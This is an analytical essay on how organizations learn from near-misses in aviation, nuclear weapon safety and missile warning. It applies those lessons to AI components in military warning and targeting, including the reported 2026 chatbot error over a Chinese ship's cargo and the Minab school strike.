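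4. NASA stamps the strip and returns it as proof of filing, without keeping a copy. The analyst removes other identifying details, so that the airport, for example, may become "ZZZ".
5. If the report reveals a hazard, NASA may send an alert to an organization that can correct it. Many reports also go into a public database, and some appear in a monthly newsletter.

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) protects anyone who files a report in two ways. First, the FAA may not use the report to punish anyone, unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. Second, if the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still record the violation but will waive the penalty if the reporter acted inadvertently, filed within ten days and has had no violation in the past five years. The waiver excludes crimes, accidents and cases that reveal a lack of competence.

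The original waiver covered everyone involved in an event, even if only one person reported it. In 1979 the FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, tried to abolish it, saying it had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in two years, while the FAA had completed 324. Supporters replied that only about 3 percent of reports concerned enforcement and that losing the rest would do more harm. The compromise limited the waiver to the person who files. Reporting did not collapse, and ASRS went from receiving a little over 5,000 reports a year in the late 1970s to 8,846 in February 2026 alone. Confidentiality and a limited waiver seem to have been enough to keep people reporting, although air traffic has also grown and filing has become easier.

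NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) counts more than 2.3 million reports and over 8,150 alerts from the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). It credits ASRS with considerable input into the 1981 rule against nonessential cockpit conversation at critical moments, but acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented. Because the reports are voluntary, their number is a poor measure of how often a problem occurs.

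Collecting reports does not ensure that anyone acts on them. InvestigateWest, a news organization, reported that the public database held only about a fifth of all reports, partly because NASA lacked the money to examine more of them in depth. Some critics thought the FAA gave the database too little attention. Pilots and controllers had reported close calls with helicopters for years before the 2025 collision over the Potomac, but the FAA had left the helicopter route in place.

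### The safety criteria of 1968

Weapons engineers had an easier task in one respect, because they could produce much of their evidence in a laboratory. The National Security Archive has published a Sandia report from October 1961 on the safety of a new kind of weapon that kept its nuclear material permanently inside. Sandia was already concerned about equipment malfunctions, which it "never assumed to be negligible", but the engineers lacked a clear standard.

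Earlier attempts to set a limit on the probability of an accidental nuclear explosion had produced very different numbers. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* describes a Pentagon study that assumed the public would tolerate such explosions about as often as major natural disasters. The study proposed a limit of one in 125 a year for atomic bombs and one in 100,000 for hydrogen bombs.

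On 14 March 1968, less than two months after the Thule crash, Carl Walske issued much stricter criteria at the Pentagon. Ullrich's *Turning Point* (2017) reproduces the wording of the first three limits below, and Weaver describes the fourth.

| Situation | Highest acceptable chance of a nuclear detonation |
|---|---|
| Normal storage and operation, before the signal that begins arming | 1 in 1,000,000,000 over a bomb's lifetime |
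| Fire, crash or other abnormal conditions, before that signal | 1 in 1,000,000 for each bomb in each accident |
| After that signal, where the detonation would endanger the aircraft | 1 in 1,000 |
| The conventional explosive goes off at a single point | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The second limit assumes that an accident has already happened, so designers can't meet it by arguing that crashes are rare. The study for Sandia had counted at least 1,200 weapons in significant accidents and incidents up to March 1968. If each of those weapons had faced abnormal conditions and only just met the limit, the chance of at least one nuclear detonation would have been roughly one in 800.

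An engineer would need about three million accidents without a detonation to be 95 percent confident that the risk of detonation in an accident is below one in a million. Sandia instead relied on tests by its new safety department, which was separate from the weapon designers. The burned circuit boards from these tests were hard to dispute, and collecting this evidence didn't require airmen to admit mistakes.

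Walske could require new weapons to meet the criteria, so the safety devices spread mainly as those weapons replaced older ones, which took more than two decades. The learning was slow, but it has lasted. Weaver writes that designers still follow essentially the same standards nearly half a century after Walske set them.

The criteria apply to the bomb or warhead, however, not to everything around it. In 2008 a maintenance crew entered a Minuteman silo in Wyoming to check a faulty sensor and found that there had been a fire five days earlier, which nobody had noticed. The warhead was undamaged, but the fire had destroyed a cable that carried pressure readings from the missile.

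### Which conditions can survive in a warning system?

Four conditions recur in these cases, though none of the organizations met all of them fully.

| Condition | Nuclear power | Aviation | Weapon design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | INPO, separate from each plant but paid by the industry | NASA, which cannot punish reporters | Sandia's safety department, then outside reviewers |
| Protection for reporters | Confidential ratings | No names, and a limited waiver of penalties | Less necessary, because tests supplied much of the evidence |
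| Feedback | Lessons go to other plants | Alerts, a newsletter and a public database | Test results go to designers and officials |
| Power to compel | The NRC, with pressure from insurers | The FAA | The Pentagon for new weapons, but weak for old ones |

Reviewers can be independent even when the material they review is secret. The physicists who reviewed weapon safety for Congress in 1990 had access to secret information but did not answer to the services that owned the weapons. A similar group could examine false warnings, as long as it could see the raw records and did not depend on NORAD or the Air Force for its budget.

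A classified system can also have someone with the power to order a correction, such as the defense secretary. Officials quickly approved NORAD's separate test facility once the danger became public.

 

However, a warning system has no insurer to raise its premiums and no outside regulator to shut it down, so the people with authority have to learn of a fault before they can act.

Protecting reporters is harder in a warning centre. ASRS can hide one pilot among thousands, but a warning centre has a small crew and a log of who was on duty at each minute, so removing names from a report would do little to hide who wrote it. A promise not to punish honest mistakes could still work, with exceptions like those in aviation for crimes and deliberate violations. The promise would need to cover minor anomalies that nobody else has noticed, and the crew would have to believe it.

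Secrecy limits feedback but doesn't have to prevent it. Cleared staff could send a short account of each anomaly to every command post and contractor that uses similar equipment, leaving out details the recipients don't need. The greater difficulty is that nobody has ever attacked the United States with nuclear missiles, so an officer who dismissed every alarm without looking at it, or a computer that filtered out every signal of a mass attack, would have been right every time so far.

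Serious false warnings are also too rare to measure how well officers handle them. To be 95 percent confident that officers mishandle fewer than one in a hundred, an investigator would need to see about 300 handled correctly in a row. At the rate of 1979 and early 1980, when there were four threat assessment conferences in 18 months, observing 300 would take more than a century.

Smaller events are much more common. NORAD held about seven routine missile display conferences a day in the same period. Reviewers could sample these and examine how the officers reached their judgement, as well as whether it was right. Real test launches and space launches can show whether the sensors fail to detect missiles, but they reveal little about how the system would handle hundreds at once. Commanders have to rely on simulated attacks, run on separate equipment, to test that.

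## What makes an AI component's errors hard to notice, reproduce and explain?

In June 1980, officers could tell that NORAD's warning messages were wrong because the numbers of missiles made no sense, and engineers traced the fault to a chip and replaced it. An AI component's errors may be harder to recognize and trace. Engineers build such a component by giving a program many labelled examples, such as recordings of past launches and of harmless heat sources. An automatic procedure then adjusts the program's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs mostly match the labels, so engineers never write out the rules the component follows. The result can be more accurate than any rule an engineer could write, but its wrong answers usually come in the same form as its right ones. *What is Human in Judgment?* notes that AI errors are often plausible but false, with no obvious sign of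 failure.

No military seems to have published an error rate for a machine-learned component in nuclear warning, so the best evidence comes from how these components work and how similar ones have failed elsewhere.

### Signals from satellites and radars

A classifier for a warning satellite might use a heat source's brightness, its position and how both change over time to score each possible label, such as missile, space launch, fire or reflected sunlight. If it mistook an unusual reflection for a missile, the duty officer would see an ordinary track with a missile label and perhaps a score of 97 percent. The officer would have to check whether a radar had detected anything, as officers did in 1979.

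A missed launch would be harder to spot, because the screen would stay empty or the log would record it as one more fire among hundreds. Agahi describes a proposal to compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of past ones, but this would probably be least reliable for a new missile with an unfamiliar signature.

A classifier's confidence scores can mislead. A score of 97 percent is well calibrated if about 97 of every 100 events with that score are labeled correctly. Engineers can check this on recorded data, but only for the kinds of event in the recordings. Many classifiers also divide 100 percent among the labels they have, so a new kind of object can still get a high score for one of those labels.

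Accuracy can also drift as a satellite's detectors age or commercial rocket launches become more common. The officer might get one extra alert a month, or one fewer, and no single duty shift would seem unusual. Abrupt changes are easier to catch. In CTC Sentinel (2025), Nicholas Clark, a statistician and former US Army intelligence officer, wrote that an algorithm for finding buildings and road junctions in satellite images performed "horribly" in North Africa if it relied on data from Europe. Anyone could see the mistakes by comparing its output with the image.

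In a crisis, countries disperse their forces and jam each other's radars, which could change a warning classifier's inputs just as abruptly. But officers would have no such image to check. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) calls the difference between peacetime and crisis data one of the key challenges in making AI safe for nuclear decisions.

### Several sensors in one picture

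A fusion model matches reports from different sensors that appear to come from the same object and combines them into one track. It could cause a false warning by joining a stray radar echo to an unrelated warm spot. The officer would then see a single object that two sensors had apparently confirmed, which is the evidence officers look for before they believe an alert.

The model could also count the same evidence twice. Suppose two sensors each make a certain false detection once in 1,000 observations. If their errors are independent, both will make it together about once in a million observations. But if the second report came from the first sensor by another route, the chance that both reports are false is one in 1,000, and a model that treats them as independent will underestimate that chance by a factor of 1,000.

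A missed signal might leave a display that looks normal but has one track too few. According to DIU's call for AI software, existing tools struggle to distinguish closely spaced objects, and if a model merged two missiles into one, the officer would see nothing odd. Drift could also be hidden. If one radar slowly lost sensitivity, the model might fill the gaps from its other sources, and the display would look just as complete even though it was based on less evidence.

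If every command post received only the same fused picture, without the direct sensor data that some of them had in 1980, they would all agree even when the picture was wrong.

### Intelligence in a paragraph

A sensor can detect a launch, but Agahi points out that judging whether the launch is a threat requires political and military context. Intelligence reports provide much of that context, and a language model could summarize hundreds of them for an officer who has time to read one page.

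A false warning might then be a single fluent sentence saying that a country was fuelling its missiles, when the original report described an exercise. In 2026 American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship after a chatbot misidentified its cargo, according to nuclear-news' *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report, sources say* (2026), a repost of CNN's reporting. A missed signal would be a sentence the model left out. The officer could discover the omission only by reading the original reports, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI could overwhelm decision-makers with information during a crisis. They would also have the least time then to read the original reports.

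Misplaced confidence is hard to detect in prose because a guess and a well-supported fact can have the same tone. Software can extract the probability a language model assigned to each word, so Clark's complaint that these models don't quantify their uncertainty is slightly too strong. But those probabilities don't measure how likely the sentence is to be true. A model may assign a high probability to the usual ending of a sentence about missile fuelling without good evidence that anyone is fuelling a missile.

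An AI component's summaries could drift after the supplier updates it. They might become a little shorter, or use "likely" where they used to have "possible". An officer who reads them every day would probably adjust to the new wording without noticing.

### An accurate detector and a rare attack

Even a very good detector would produce mostly false alerts, because attacks are so rare. Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, can be used to work out how many. Suppose that:

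- A classifier judges 10,000 heat events a year.
- A real attack happens once a century and appears as one event, so one event in a million is an attack.
- The classifier flags 99.9 percent of attacks and 0.1 percent of harmless events.

The chance that a flagged event is an attack equals the chance of an attack that the classifier flags, divided by the chance of any flag:

(0.000001 × 0.999) ÷ (0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.999999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.001

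About one alert in 1,000 would be real. That share would be much higher if a second, independent sensor with the same error rates also flagged the event, or if a crisis had already raised the chance of an attack.

| Evidence | Ordinary day: one event in a million is an attack | Crisis: one event in 1,000 is an attack |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor flags the event | 0.1% | 50% |
| Two independent sensors flag it | 50% | 99.9% |

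The same alert on the screen therefore means very different things on different days. A fusion model that counts one report twice would wrongly move the officer from the first row to the second. The example is simplified in two ways. Nobody knows how likely an attack is, and a large attack would produce many detections and be easier to recognize.

These figures also make it hard to learn from experience. Officers would see about ten false alerts a year and would be right to doubt each one until another sensor confirmed it. After a few years they would have a quick routine for clearing alerts and little reason to investigate them. The classifier would miss an attack about once every 100,000 years. Even if its true miss rate were 50 percent instead of 0.1 percent, it would miss only one attack every two centuries, so its operators would be very unlikely to discover the higher rate from attacks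 alone.

### Why people accept plausible answers

Silent absorption often begins when someone accepts a plausible output without checking it. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for excessive reliance on automated advice. It can lead to errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alert.

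*What is Human in Judgment?* tested errors of commission among 236 West Point cadets and 702 university-educated members of the public of similar age. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice and could change their answer. When an AI gave wrong advice in the easier rounds, cadets followed it about 8 percent of the time and the public about 18 percent, after adjustment for differences between the groups.

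This is encouraging about military training, although the cadets were students in no danger. They were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer if the researchers described the source of the advice as extensively tested. In this experiment the description had no connection with whether the advice was right, though it would normally be sensible to give more weight to a tested source. An AI component in a warning centre would presumably also be described as extensively tested.

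The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. This is weak evidence of distrust because, judging by the number of trials, the figure appears to include people whose first answer already agreed with the advice. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, which matter most when a classifier misses a launch.

In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people labelled data with help from an AI. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. Earlier findings on the effect of time pressure are ambiguous, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI. So it would be premature to assume that the few minutes available in a missile alert make people trust the computer more.

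Greater accuracy can make the problem worse. According to a research review cited in *What is Human in Judgment?*, people make more of these errors with automation that is consistently accurate than with automation whose accuracy varies. A more accurate classifier would still be worth having because it makes fewer errors in total, but people might be less likely to notice each remaining error. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* reports that Wharton researchers found users relied on a language model's judgement even when they knew it was wrong. Defense One also found little evidence that the Pentagon was monitoring how AI affected its users.

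### How a noticed error can still disappear

Sometimes a later check catches the error, but nobody records what caused it. Suppose a classifier flags a missile, the radar shows nothing, and the duty officer clears the alert within a minute. The safeguard has worked, but if the officer logs only "no threat", an engineer can't tell later whether sunlight, a fire or a failing detector caused the alert, or whether last month's alert had the same cause.

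Operators may also learn to work around a fault. Suppose a classifier often mistakes gas flares at one oil field for launches. Experienced officers begin to dismiss every alert from that area, much as sailors on the USS John S. McCain disabled a touch screen that kept moving the rudder. New officers copy the habit without learning the reason for it. If engineers then use the officers' decisions as training labels, the next version of the classifier will learn to ignore the area too, including any real launch there. This risk is plausible because DIU wants to feed analytics from the software's use back into its training.

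An upstream filter, such as Northrop Grumman's software for reducing false tracks, can remove the evidence before any officer sees it. If the filter deletes the tracks it rejects, nobody can later check whether one of them was real. Keeping them helps only if someone regularly looks at a sample.

Retraining can also change the system before anyone investigates. DIU lists automated retraining and deployment among the features it would favour in a bid. NORAD's inquiry into the November 1979 alert took four months. If a supplier retrained a classifier every month, an equally long inquiry would end four versions after the error. Investigators might find that the current version handled the same signal correctly and close the case. That version might have learned to recognize that kind of signal, or it might have changed just enough to get this one example right.

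### Why a rerun can give a different answer

NORAD could not reproduce the failure of November 1979. To reproduce an AI error, investigators need to run the same inputs through the same model and get the same output, which is difficult, especially with a language model.

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software then usually picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. Two runs on the same input can therefore differ even if nothing has gone wrong. Engineers can remove this randomness by setting a value called the temperature to zero, which makes the software always pick the most probable token.

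A language model can give different outputs for the same prompt, even at temperature zero. When *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) repeated prompts at that setting, GPT-4o mini's outputs differed about a quarter of the time and Llama 3.1 8B's less than a tenth. Both are small, older models, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current ones, but the cause applies to language models generally.

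Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself before adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server usually processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch's size can change the order of the additions. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) adds that users cannot see this batching. A warning centre's servers would probably be busiest in a crisis, so an investigator who reran a prompt later, at a quieter time, might not recreate the conditions.

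The rounding differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely. If "possible" replaces "probable" early in a summary, every later word depends on that choice. A forum summary titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers.

The hardware a model runs on can also affect its output. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan and colleagues (2025) ran models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. One reasoning model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems had a standard deviation of up to 9 percent across these combinations.

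This variation has limits. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) examined thousands of outputs from OpenAI's models with the random choices fixed, and found that differences were sparse and concentrated at a few points in the text. Rounding also matters much less for a signal classifier, because a change of a millionth in its score alters the classification only if the score was almost exactly at the threshold.

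Investigators may also unknowingly run a different model from the one that made the error. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), cloud suppliers may silently replace a model with a new version under the same name. OpenAI provides a "fingerprint" with each response to help users track such changes. A military customer could insist on keeping a fixed copy, but it would need to keep the surrounding software too, since identical models have performed differently when different companies ran them.

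An input can be missing from the record because nobody thought of it as an input. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared one model's answers on different types of GPU, the processors that run most AI models. The software automatically added the current date to the model's instructions. When a set of tests ran past midnight, up to 37.6 percent of the prompts gave different answers on different processors, although the answers would otherwise have matched. The researchers could easily have blamed the hardware. In a warning system, unrecorded inputs might include the time, the status of another sensor or an earlier message in the same session.

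### No failed chip to replace

Reproducing an AI component's error exactly doesn't explain it. The error comes from the combined effect of a great many weights, most of which also contribute to correct outputs. Engineers can hide parts of the input and see how the classifier's score changes, which may show that it relied on, say, the brightness in the first ten seconds. They still have to work out why training produced that reliance and whether it will cause other errors.

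Developers usually fix an error by adding similar examples to the training data and retraining the model. Retraining changes many weights at once, so it may fix the known error and introduce a new one elsewhere. The Nuclear Threat Initiative argues that reviewers may no longer be able to assume that a system will behave largely as designed, or that they can test it adequately.

The people who understand the model best may also know little about how the military used it. Defense One reports that Anthropic, an AI company, learned only after a January 2026 raid into Venezuela that the military had used its tools to plan it. A former senior military official guessed that such companies might have one or two people on site, if any, to help users.

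However, the lack of a faulty part could sometimes help investigators find a better answer, because they would have more reason to look for other causes. NORAD's most useful corrections in 1980 went beyond the faulty chip to the design of NORAD's messages. The root cause of an AI error may likewise be something people can identify and change, such as a gap in the training data, a badly chosen threshold or a decision to delete rejected tracks.

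### What 3,000 clean tests can prove

After retraining a model, engineers need to find out whether the repair worked. Suppose a classifier makes no mistakes on 3,000 recorded events. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent tests without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest error rate consistent with the result at 95 percent confidence is the *p* that makes this chance 5 percent. For a small *p*, that is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 3,000 events, this approximation, known as the rule of three, gives an error rate of about 1 in 1,000.

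A classifier that passes 3,000 tests without an error could still have an error rate of one in 1,000. If it judges 10,000 events a year, that means ten errors a year. To show that it makes fewer than one error in ten years, engineers would need about 300,000 error-free tests.

The tests also have to be independent. If engineers made the 3,000 events by slightly altering 30 real launches 100 times each, the result might be little more informative than 30 tests, which could not rule out an error rate of about 10 percent. The recordings must resemble the events the classifier will face, and nobody has a recording of a nuclear attack. Strictly speaking, the count also restarts after each retraining, because the earlier tests were of a different model.

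### The case that AI would make learning easier

Many of these difficulties are worse with people. Nobody could rerun Stanislav Petrov's night shift with the sun at a slightly different angle to see whether he would have made the same decision, but engineers could run a classifier on that scene thousands of times, changing one detail at a time, to find the point at which its answer changed. If they did this before the system entered service, they could find some errors without a near-miss.

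Software can also record what it received and produced at each moment. DIU expects its system to take in about 20 to 30 megabytes of data a minute in normal conditions. At the higher rate, a year of data would be about 16 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. An automatic record would avoid gaps like those in Petrov's log, and it would not depend on a tired officer's memory or anyone's willingness to admit a mistake. It would also preserve what the officer saw before anyone knew the outcome, which would help investigators avoid hindsight.

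Engineers could turn past false warnings into permanent tests. Every new version of a model would have to correctly handle the rising moon, the falling rocket body, the 2s in place of zeros and the sunlight on high clouds. Programmers already use such regression tests to stop old faults from returning. A test based on the simulation tape from the Tampa incident of 1962 might have shown in 1979 that NORAD's new computers had the same weakness. The tests would keep lessons in use after the officers who learned them had left, though engineers would probably have to simulate some of the older signals.

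AI could also find anomalies that people miss, beyond the faulty sensors that Agahi mentions. Engineers could run two differently trained classifiers on all the stored data and examine each disagreement. If the classifiers disagreed on 1 percent of 10,000 events a year, a reviewer would have a manageable load of about two cases a week. This would catch some missed signals that had caused no alarm. It would work less well if both classifiers had learned from the same incomplete data, because they might then make the same mistake.

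Engineers have also made progress in getting a model to give the same answer each time it is rerun. Thinking Machines Lab changed its software so that the order of additions no longer depended on batch size, and all 1,000 of its test runs then gave the same answer. Cooper and colleagues made the main calculations in a language model match to the last digit on three generations of GPU in all seven of their test cases, although their method did not cover every part of the model. It ran 1.17 to 3.1 times faster than the best earlier method.

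Once somebody suspects that a classifier has made a mistake, an investigator with the full inputs, a saved copy of the model and repeatable calculations could learn more about it in a day than NORAD's board learned about the November alert in four months. That evidence would be much less useful if nobody looked at it, and the organization has to decide to collect it before the error occurs.

Repeatable calculations are also slower. In Thinking Machines Lab's speed test, an improved version of its repeatable software took 42 seconds to do work that the standard software did in 26. DIU requires results within five seconds and would prefer two, and its call does not mention repeatable outputs. A contractor that had to choose between speed and repeatability would have good reason to choose speed.

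## What followed the AI-related incidents reported in the US military in 2026?

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces relied heavily on AI to choose targets. Two incidents from the war give some of the best public evidence so far of how a military organization handles an error involving AI. The first was a near-miss in which a chatbot's mistake almost led American forces to board a Chinese ship. In the second, an American missile hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 150 people. It is still disputed how much AI contributed to the strike.

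### A Chinese ship's cargo

CNN's Katie Bo Lillis and Zachary Cohen revealed the ship incident on 18 September 2026. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) retells their account in detail. In the spring, an analyst at Special Operations Command, which oversees America's commando units, gave a chatbot intelligence about the cargo manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined this with open sources and classified signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

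The formatting may have mattered as much as the original error. An officer who saw the answer in a chat window would have known where it came from and might have doubted it. In the standard format, it looked like the intelligence reports that officers are used to trusting.

The military prepared to intercept the ship. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board when officials examined the report more closely, discovered the chatbot's mistake, and called off the operation.

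This account depends on four sources CNN did not name. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, two described the boarding party and the other two described the aircraft. Only one said the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war".

Accounts based on CNN's story also differ on who found the error. Ynet and an AFP article in The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), credit officials, while The Jerusalem Post credits an analyst at Special Operations Command. If the command that wrote the report caught the error, its own checks worked, though very late, but if the officers planning the boarding caught it, everyone who handled the report before them had missed it.

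CNN could not learn what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. A public chatbot could hardly have searched classified databases, so the analyst probably used a government system or a commercial model on a classified network. An investigator would need to know which, because that determines who holds the records and whether anyone can rerun the request on the same version of the model. The Pentagon and the command's Pacific branch, which had supplied the information about the cargo, did not answer CNN's questions.

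Biddle (2026) argues in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the incident could have led to human extinction. A boarding could have escalated, but it would have had to escalate much further to become a nuclear war. In 1993 the United States accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces shadowed it for weeks, an inspection in a Saudi port found no such chemicals, and the dispute ended in angry diplomatic exchanges. An armed boarding during a war would have been more dangerous, but the *Yinhe* case shows that intelligence agencies could make this kind of mistake without a chatbot. In 2026, AI seems to have made it quicker for one analyst to turn a wrong guess into a finished report.

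### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives the death toll as 156, including 120 children. An earlier Defense One article, *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM*, puts it at 175.

The school building had once belonged to a neighbouring Iranian military base, but a fence had separated the two since sometime between 2013 and 2016. The American target database still listed the building as military. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes an investigation by the Los Angeles Times, reports that an intelligence analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a digital tool not linked to the target database. Staff reviewed the building several times after that, but nobody corrected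 the entry.

This was very close to a case of silent absorption. Someone noticed and recorded the error seven years before the strike, but the note never reached the commanders who could have acted on it.

Old satellite images, which press reports often blame, may only partly explain the strike on the Iranian school. According to The Decoder, the military used images that were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019. CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American press reports, says that commercial images from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. If both reports are right, a careful viewer might have recognised the school even in the old images.

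The database's problems were already known. It dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on people typing in updates, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. In 2020, GAO pointed out long-standing deficiencies. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some of the military's target data was 10 or 20 years old.

### How much did AI contribute?

American planners used the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. Maven combines intelligence from many sources to suggest targets, matches weapons to them and assesses the damage afterwards. Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, writes that it supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran. Maven's use in the Minab strike is therefore very weak evidence that it caused the mistake, because planners also used it for the strikes that hit the right targets.

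The Pentagon's own review provides more specific evidence, though only through leaks. In September, Bloomberg reported that the investigators blamed faulty intelligence, outdated images and too much reliance on Maven. According to CCTV's summary, some staff at Central Command, which ran the war, had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information about possible targets. A spokesperson for Palantir, Maven's supplier, said that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence. If both accounts are true, the staff were relying on a check that Palantir did not think it was providing.

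Some headlines went well beyond these findings. For example, IBTimes UK published *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026), although the article's own summary also lists outdated intelligence and cuts to staff who work to prevent civilian harm, alongside reliance on AI. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely done what their designers intended.

The role of Claude, Anthropic's language model, is even less certain. The Decoder reports that Claude was part of Maven and suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but Defense One describes it as an add-on that helps people use Maven's other components and does not recommend targets itself. Neither account shows that Claude had anything to do with the entry for the school. According to Defense One, Pentagon policy still requires people to select every target.

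Defense One argues that Maven let planners produce targets faster than people could check them. American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, although planners had presumably prepared many of them in advance. Speed may explain why nobody caught the mistake at the end, but not why the entry had been wrong for years. It is unclear whether Central Command used the military's optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the program that became Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

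The most plausible explanation is that the error came from people and databases, and that misplaced trust in Maven made people less likely to find it. The full review could change this explanation, for example if it turns out that Maven ranked the school highly or that a planner overrode a warning.

### Unpublished findings, and dozens of changes

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible for the strike, according to CCTV's summary, but the public has had to wait much longer.

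| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| March | The Pentagon opened an independent investigation and the press reported preliminary findings |
| June | The investigation was in its final stages |
| July | CNN reported that the Pentagon had delayed a related intelligence review, and lawmakers demanded the findings |
| September | Bloomberg reported the main findings from unnamed officials |
| 26 November | The Pentagon had still not published them |

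These dates come from Defense One, O'Connor, CCTV, The Jerusalem Post (*Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*), KABC (*Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike*, 2026), and Stewart and Ali (*Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In November, almost nine months after the strike, the legal scholars Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) had to assess its legality in *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* without the Pentagon's report.

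The military made changes before publication. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relies on Bloomberg, reports that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the system. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use. Central Command also added more public information to its targeting process and tightened its reviews of planned targets. Its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, had by then testified only that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

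If the report is accurate, this is real learning, because Maven now performs a check that some staff had wrongly assumed it already performed. The check could also catch errors at many other sites. But Maven still cannot correct the military's main intelligence databases, so a wrong entry can stay there until a person changes it. Staff may also trust the flags too much and check less carefully when none appears.

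The military has also lost people who could have helped it learn. Allam (2026) reported in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that in 2025 the Pentagon ended its program for reducing civilian harm. Zhang (2026) wrote in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* that Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. One person can't check many decisions in a war with thousands of strikes. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards", whoever or whatever made the decision.

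### The senators' letter

Within days of CNN's report, three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. In the letter, quoted at length in IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), they wanted inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of government departments, to have unrestricted access to investigate both incidents. They also asked whether there had been other significant failures of AI-enabled targeting unknown to the public, and called for more disclosure of the investigators' findings.

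The letter adds no evidence about either case. It cites "public reports" and, with suitable caution, refers to a "potential AI-hallucination" in the ship incident. The senators may have learned of the incidents from the press, as Congress often did with nuclear weapons accidents, or from classified briefings they could not mention.

The target database's true error rate is unknown, but it would be surprising if the only serious mistake were the one at a school full of children. If the database was wrong about just one site in 1,000, about 13 of the 13,000 targets that American forces had struck by the end of the first month would have been mistakes. Many of those might have been empty buildings, which nobody would have had much reason to investigate.

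The senators also wrote that strong standards should ensure that no intelligence report contains errors made by AI. No standard could guarantee that, but a more practical rule would require analysts to say where they had used AI, and a second person to check the finding against the original documents before anyone circulated it.

Such an inquiry could protect secrets and still publish its main conclusions. The Pentagon's inspector general completed a review of the department's civilian-harm plan in May 2026, during the war, and released it with redactions. Crow, Warren and other lawmakers cite that review in a letter to Hegseth. Even a short public summary of the ship incident could include what kind of chatbot the analyst used, who approved the report and whether other commands received a warning.

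### What each organization learned

The five steps of learning show how differently the two cases went.

| Step | Chinese ship | Minab school |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Officials or an analyst found the error shortly before the boarding | An analyst saw the change of use in 2019, but planners missed it |
| Report | The warning arrived in time to stop the operation | The 2019 note did not reach commanders |
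| Investigate | The immediate cause is known, but not why the report got through | Investigators reportedly found several causes |
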